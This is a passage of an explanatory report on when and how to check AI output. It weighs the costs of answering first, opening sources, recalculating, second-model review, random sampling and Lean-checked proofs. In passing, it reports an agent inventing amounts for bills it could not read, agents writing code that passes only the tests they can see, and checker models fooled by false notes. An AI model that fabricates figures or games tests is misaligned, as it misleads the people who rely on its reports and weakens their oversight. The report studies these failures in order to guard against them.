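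In the reanalysed experiments, feedback without explanations made no clear difference, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Feedback should help, because it shows people when they and the AI were right, but perhaps they saw too few mistakes to learn what kind of case the AI gets wrong. If it was right on 80% of a typical experiment's 30 cases, it made about six errors. An explanation might help people see the pattern sooner.

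### What happens as AI improves

Amin and colleagues use their model to predict how long a team's advantage lasts. They assume that a better AI gathers more evidence from the same pool, so the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has stays roughly constant as the AI improves.

The earlier tests can illustrate this. Suppose the person has h tests and the AI has a, of which both have s. A person who ignores the overlap adds up all the results and divides by h + a, which gives each shared test a double weight. The error variance is

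(h + a + 2s)/(h + a)².

Someone who counted every test once would have a variance of 1/(h + a − s). In this example, the person has 12 tests and already knows three-quarters of the AI's evidence. Lower numbers are better:

| AI's tests | Shared tests | Person alone | AI alone | Team that ignores overlap | Team that counts each test once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | **0.083** | 0.250 | 0.086 | 0.077 |
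| 8 | 6 | 0.083 | 0.125 | **0.080** | 0.071 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.083 | 0.083 | **0.073** | 0.067 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.083 | **0.063** | 0.066 | 0.063 |

The bold figures show the best choice when people ignore the overlap. At first the person does best alone, because the weak AI offers one new test and repeats three. Then the team does best. Finally, the AI has all 12 of the person's tests and four more, so the person can only make its estimate worse by counting those 12 again.

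All three stages occur only when overlap is moderately high. If the person has less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps, so the team does best from the start until the AI alone overtakes it. If overlap is very high and both start with the same background knowledge, the team is never the best choice, and the AI should replace the person as soon as it becomes more accurate.

In the model, the team's advantage ends because the AI improves while the person keeps making the same mistake. The last column of the table shows the results for a person who combines the evidence perfectly. That person would never do worse than the AI, because they would follow it whenever they had nothing to add. Amin and colleagues conclude that teaching people to use AI better would postpone the point at which the AI should work alone. Developers could also postpone that point by training AI to supply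 what people lack, which would reduce the overlap.

The model's prediction that AI will eventually overtake the team depends on the AI obtaining most of the person's evidence. Suppose the AI can never get six of the person's 12 test results, perhaps because they come from examining a patient. Even if it collects 100 results, including the other six, the formula gives the team a variance of 0.0099, compared with 0.0100 for the AI alone. The team is still slightly more accurate despite double-counting the six shared results, but the person's time would probably cost more than the extra accuracy is worth.

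## Methods of checking AI output and what each costs

Even someone who can't improve an AI system's average accuracy may want to check the few answers on which a mistake would be expensive. A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss if nobody catches it > cost of the check.

Suppose an AI-drafted contract has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that would cost a firm $5,000, and a lawyer's review catches 60% of such mistakes. The review saves the firm an average of 2% × 60% × $5,000 = $60, so it is worth buying at $30 but not at $200.

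A second review is worth less than the first because the chance that a mistake remains after the first is only about 0.8%. Another review with the same catch rate is worth about $24, or less if the second lawyer tends to overlook the same things as the first. Better AI also makes checking less valuable. Once the chance of a mistake falls below 1%, the $30 review costs more than it saves.

The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. If the lawyer also introduces an equally expensive mistake into one in every hundred sound contracts, these mistakes cost $49 per contract on average and reduce the benefit from $60 to $11.

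Nobody knows exactly what share of AI errors a check will catch or how much harm a missed error will do, but the harm varies far more. One check may catch 30% of errors and another 90%, a factor of three, while a wrong drug dose can do thousands of times as much damage as a wrong date in a newsletter. A rough estimate of the harm is therefore usually enough to decide what to check first.

### Forming an answer first

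One way to check AI output is for the person to write down an answer, even a rough one, before looking at the AI's. This catches errors about things the person already knows, because a written answer makes a conflict hard to overlook. It misses errors that the person and the AI share.

People are less likely to rely too much on an AI recommendation if they make their own decision before seeing it, according to earlier research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026). The kidney doctors who answered before seeing GPT-5's suggestion almost never gave up a right answer, but they also kept many wrong ones. In the trial with a customised GPT-4, doctors who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first. Because people who answer first can hold on to wrong answers as well as right ones, the method suits people who are about as good as the AI or better.

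Redoing the AI's work by hand takes the most time of any checking method, and redoing all of it cancels the time the AI saved. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) discusses a test in which eight AI models extracted data from thousands of published studies. Together they took less than an hour to do work that would take a person more than 6,500 hours, but their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the kind of data. In another sample, researchers who extracted data by hand took between less than one hour and more than 6.5 hours per article.

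Working out only a rough answer takes much less time. Someone who expects a total of around $40,000 will notice if the AI reports $400,000. Before opening an AI's report, a reader can take ten minutes to list the points a good one should cover. This can reveal omissions, which are hard to notice in a finished text. The list has to come from the reader's own knowledge or from the original material. Macnamara warns that even an AI that only highlights the key passages in an article may lead a researcher to neglect the rest.

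### Opening the cited source

To check a claim against its source, the reader finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim word by word, including the date, the place and the group of people it describes. A passage that gives a rate of 12% for women over 60 does not support a claim about adults in general.

Checking the AI's claims against the sources it cites catches invented sources, invented quotations and real sources that the AI has misdescribed. It misses errors in the sources themselves and contrary evidence that the AI left out. As an example of such omissions, Macnamara notes that a careful researcher reads an article's supplements, earlier versions and published data, while an AI model that has only the article can seem to have considered everything.

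The time it takes to check a citation depends on how easily the reader can find the supporting passage. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, studied the difficulties that academic researchers have in checking AI answers, including unclear sourcing and answers that were not faithful to their source. A link to a 200-page document is a poor citation even if the document supports the claim, because the reader may need half an hour to confirm that it does.

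A citation can also discourage people from checking. In an experiment on AI search, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026, *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*) found that cues meant to encourage checking did not make people more likely to check, and that highly credible sources made them less likely to. People checked more when they already doubted the information. An AI model can attach a respected name to a false claim as easily as to a true one, so checking less because of a credible source is sensible only if that source supports the claim. Readers should choose what to check based on the consequences of an error, not on how doubtful the answer looks.

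### Recalculating and running tests

Recalculating figures catches arithmetic errors and often takes only seconds. Suppose an AI-written summary reports that sales rose from $40 million to $52 million, "an increase of 23%". The increase is actually 12/40, or 30%. The AI divided by the new figure instead of the old one.

For a spreadsheet, the checker should compare the entries with the original documents. The agent that made up amounts for scanned bills it couldn't read may well have added them correctly, in which case recalculating its totals would have found nothing wrong. For a program, the checker runs it on cases with known answers, though this misses errors in any situation the cases don't cover. The cases include some that the AI had no access to, since an agent can write code that passes only the tests it can access.

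An agent can also run the tests itself and correct its work until it passes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a theoretical model of how much human effort AI-assisted work requires. In the model, good automatic tests reduce that effort because the agent can use them to correct many of its own mistakes, but without tests a person has to review everything. Even perfect tests don't remove the work of deciding what the program should do, and a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the right one is.

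### Asking a different model

A second AI model will check a long document in a minute or two for very little money. It should be a different model, because a chatbot asked to confirm its own answer, as the lawyer in *Mata* asked his to do, is likely to repeat the mistake.

A second model catches fewer of the first one's errors when both tend to make the same ones. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the second would catch 90% of the first one's errors, and only 1.2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on difficult questions. At that correlation, the second model would catch only 36% of the first one's errors, and 6.9% of the agreed answers would be wrong.

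A model that checks another's work also tends to accept reassuring statements. Liu and Gao asked AI models from four companies to find security flaws in code, and gave them notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. When a note wrongly stated that a necessary safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that wrongly reported a missing check never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it.

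Rewording the instructions did not reliably solve this. The best wording raised accuracy by 18 points on one set of code but failed on a new set. Checking each note in a separate request, then showing the model which notes were false, regained 12 points on new code for one model and half as much for another, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

These results concern code, but they suggest a sensible way to check other kinds of work with a second model. The user gives it one claim at a time with the source, and leaves out the first model's answer, its reasons and any assurance that someone has already checked the claim.

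Asking a model how confident it is, or to explain itself, is not a substitute for checking its answers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the independent researcher Brianne Lee had six models match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages. Three models did no better than guessing while reporting average confidence of 73% to 88%. Five of the six reported no higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. After being given the correct ages, one model reported stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, but without the answers it was the least accurate and most confident of the six. Lee used only three texts, and chose them because the youngest writer sounded the oldest, so the results do not show how often models make this mistake. Shi and colleagues found that confidence was a moderately useful guide on a much wider range of questions.

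### Checking a random sample

When an AI system has produced thousands of similar items, a person can check a random sample and estimate the error rate for the rest. The sample must be random, because people who choose what to check tend to pick items that are short, interesting or easy.

AI output can contain errors even when a sample of it has none. If a share p of the items are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a checker who finds no errors in n items can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is at most about 3/n.

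| Items checked, all correct | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

When a collection is large, its exact size has almost no effect on how much a sample reveals about it. Finding no errors in a sample of thirty items is about as informative for a collection of a thousand as for a collection of a million.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues used OpenAI models to screen papers, read those that qualified and extract the results. They checked 30 papers themselves at each step, and called this a "sanity check" because the samples were small and the checkers were not independent. Even if all 30 papers at a step had been correct, up to about 10% of the AI's work at that step could still have been wrong.

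They also had a model from another company, Claude Fable 5.1, audit 30 papers at each step. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading. The disagreements after full reading arose because the auditor could not open the papers, so the 83% is a poor measure of accuracy. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted results. By the same rule, up to 10% of the 420 papers, or about 40, could still contain an error of this kind. If the auditor catches only 60% of errors, that limit rises to about 17%. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

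Small samples are worst at finding rare but important errors. The AI rejected 13,092 of 15,495 records based on their titles and abstracts. If only 1% of those rejections were wrong, it excluded 131 papers that deserved a full reading, which is a large number compared with the 420 it kept. A random sample of 30 decisions would include about 25 rejections, with nearly an 80% chance that none of them were mistaken.

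Sampling corrects only the items in the sample. It helps someone decide whether to use the whole collection, check all of it or send it back. It is of little use for one report with 60 claims, since finding no errors in a sample of ten would still leave an error rate of up to 30% possible.

### Machine-checked proofs

A computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People or AI models can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language. Mathlib is Lean's public library of definitions and theorems.

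In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it, and would understand very little at that speed. Yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct within a day.

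They could do this because a program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI model wrote the steps, how confident the writer was, or how persuasive the explanation is. If one step in 17 million is invalid, the program rejects the proof.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files in the proof compiled without errors and that several independently written programs then accepted it. One took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a powerful computer. Older versions of two programs could not process the proof because they did not support one of its constructions, but they did not find a mistake in it.

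#### What people still had to confirm

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement written in the code. People had to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the zeta function. Mathematicians already knew that the negative even numbers are zeros, and the hypothesis concerns the other zeros. The number 1 must be excluded separately because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

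A small change could have made the statement trivially true. If it had excluded every s whose real part is not 1/2, Lean would have accepted a one-line proof. Experts in Lean and number theory therefore had to check the definition of the zeta function and each exclusion. They had done so before the proof existed, because the statement was already in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the statement to Mathlib.

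Two further points needed attention:

- *The theorem in the code had to match the statement in Mathlib.* Two independent programs compared them and found them identical.
- *The proof could not assume what it set out to prove.* Lean lets a writer add axioms, which it accepts without proof. Sutherland's log shows that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The checking programs can have faults too. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept a false proof, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians. So the communities used several checkers, including two with formal proofs that they could not accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

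The same post explains why the phrase "checked in Lean" can mislead when AI has written the code. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. In around 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage of the post that the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only an intermediate result from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Someone who saw that the code compiled and looked no further would still have drawn the wrong conclusion. (A sign error led to the retraction of three of the papers without any Lean code.)

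Verifying a proof in Lean now takes less human work, because AI does most of the translation into Lean and the person mainly reads the definitions and the final statement. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. The method works only for claims that someone can state exactly in formal terms, such as that a formula follows from its assumptions. It can't establish that a drug is safe or that customers will buy a product.

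### The verification burden

For most office work no such program exists, so a person has to do the checking. Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the time and mental effort this takes the "verification burden" in her essay *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, 2026; first published in The Conversation in November). The term comes from a 2026 conference paper on information systems. Feigh divides the burden into three parts.

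The cognitive burden comes from not knowing whether there is an error, where it is or what it looks like. Checking also has no clear end, whereas a writer usually knows when a document is finished. Smoothly written text also seems more believable. The burden is heaviest when AI has produced work that the person could not have done. Feigh cites an experiment in which an AI's reasoning helped people find mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

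Checking takes more time when the checker finds a mistake, because they then have to correct the work and check it again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if the fix took more work.

The *motivational* burden arises because most checks find nothing. People become less watchful when a system is usually right, and airport security screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones. Under the cost rule, checking is therefore worth less as AI improves, because mistakes become rarer and checkers catch a smaller share of them. If the chance of a mistake in the $5,000 contract drops from 2% to 0.5%, and boredom lowers the lawyer's catch rate from 60% to 40%, the value of the review falls from $60 to $10.

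Feigh's main measurement of lost time is METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. She says the longer times include a verification step. But METR randomised whether programmers could use AI, not whether they checked its output, so the slowdown also reflects writing instructions, waiting and everything else that AI changed, and the trial does not measure how much time checking alone adds.

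#### How much time people spend

The direct measurements are surveys, and they give very different answers:

| Survey | What workers reported |
|---|---|
| Workday, January 2026 | 85% saved one to seven hours a week with AI, but lost about 40% of that time correcting and checking |
| Glean, 2026 | 6.4 hours a week giving AI information, supervising it and correcting it |

The first comes from Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI 'brain fry' shows the hidden cost of workplace automation* and the second from People Matters. Workday's figures amount to between 24 minutes and 2 hours 48 minutes of checking a week, which leaves a net saving of 36 minutes to 4 hours 12 minutes. Glean's total is higher partly because it includes 2.3 hours spent supplying information, which is part of giving instructions. Both companies sell workplace software and relied on workers' own estimates, a kind of evidence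 that was wrong by a wide margin in METR's trial. Both report that checking takes a substantial share of the time people spend on AI, but neither shows that it takes all of the time saved.

Supervising AI is also tiring. Big Medium's *When using AI leads to brain fry* quotes research by Boston Consulting Group in which workers whose AI tools needed a high degree of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. These jobs may also be harder in other ways, so the tools may not be responsible for all of the difference. An engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) reported working harder with AI than before, because they were accountable for the code and so had to read it line by line.

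#### Who does the checking

When people skip a check, someone else often has to do the work. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* describes a survey of 1,150 American employees by BetterUp and Stanford researchers. In the previous month, 40% had received "workslop", AI-written material that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort out what is missing or wrong. If a sender saves an hour but each of five colleagues loses 20 minutes, the group loses 40 minutes overall, yet a survey of senders alone would record a gain. *AI Debt* (2026) therefore argues that organisations should measure the time saved across a whole process, and proposes review before release and automatic tests of citations.

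When many people will use the same material, one careful check takes less time than many careless ones. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which examines AI-written study materials in a university course, recommends that a named tutor check them before release instead of leaving this to students. If a tutor needs five hours and 300 students would each need ten minutes, the tutor's five hours save the students 50. The tutor is also more likely to recognise a mistake in a subject the students are only beginning to learn. But a mistake the tutor misses reaches all 300 students, who may trust the material more because someone has approved it.

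### When checking cancels the gain

Someone who checks everything may lose all the time that AI saved. Suppose an AI model takes minutes to draft a document that a person would need five hours to write. If the draft contains 80 claims and each takes four minutes to verify, checking them all takes five hours and 20 minutes, which is longer than the person would have needed to write the document.

Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, takes Feigh's essay as proof that this is the normal result and concludes that AI is "much more trouble than it's worth". Feigh is more careful. She accepts that experiments have found real gains in office work and writes that the research does not establish a universal "tax" for checking. She argues that the speed of a first draft is not enough to measure productivity.

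*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that the length of a text is a poor guide to how long it will take to check. A one-line claim about a new drug may require a laboratory experiment, while a long table of currency conversions can take a minute to verify. The checker's knowledge also matters. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), participants in hackathons, events where teams build software in a day or two, could not reliably judge AI output in fields they didn't understand. Checking also seemed to be among the first things they dropped when time ran short. Reserving time in advance to check the claims that matter can prevent this.

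### A checking plan for one report

Suppose a small company that makes children's night-lights is considering selling them in another country. An AI agent writes a 12-page report on the idea with 60 factual claims. The owner's time is worth $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, and earlier reports suggest that about 3% of the agent's claims are wrong.

Before opening the report, the owner spends ten minutes listing what it must cover, such as safety certificates, import duty, the cost of returns and competitors' prices. With this list, the owner can notice if the report has nothing on returns, which checking its 60 claims would not reveal.

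The owner then sorts the claims by what would happen if they were wrong:

| Claims | Number | Loss if one is wrong | Check | Catch rate | Benefit of checking one | Cost of checking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive, such as the certificate required | 6 | $20,000 | Look up the answer independently in official sources, then compare | 90% | $540 | $20 |
| Supporting, such as a competitor's price | 24 | $300 | Open the cited source and find the passage | 80% | $7.20 | $5 |
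| Background, such as the year a retailer opened | 30 | $20 | None (figures are for opening the source) | 80% | $0.48 | $5 |

The first two groups take two hours each to check. The owner spends another 20 minutes redoing the profit calculation from the suppliers' original quotations, and leaves the background claims unchecked or deletes them. Checking takes four and a half hours in all, including the list. If instructing the agent took an hour and writing the report by hand would have taken 16, the company saves ten and a half hours. Giving all 60 claims the most thorough check would have taken 20 hours, longer than writing the report by hand.

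After the checks, most of the remaining risk is in the six decisive claims. The expected loss from undetected errors is $360 for those six, $43 for the supporting claims and $18 for the background. The owner could best use another ten minutes by asking a different AI model with web search about each decisive claim, without showing it the first answer. Even if this caught only a third of the remaining errors in those claims, it would reduce the expected loss by about $120.

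The owner should also record how long each check took and what it found. If four of the 24 supporting claims are wrong, the 3% estimate was far too low, and someone who knows the country's rules should check the decisive claims again. Checking the background claims one by one would still not be worthwhile, because at $5 a check it makes sense only if more than 31% of them are wrong. A report with that many errors should go back to the agent.
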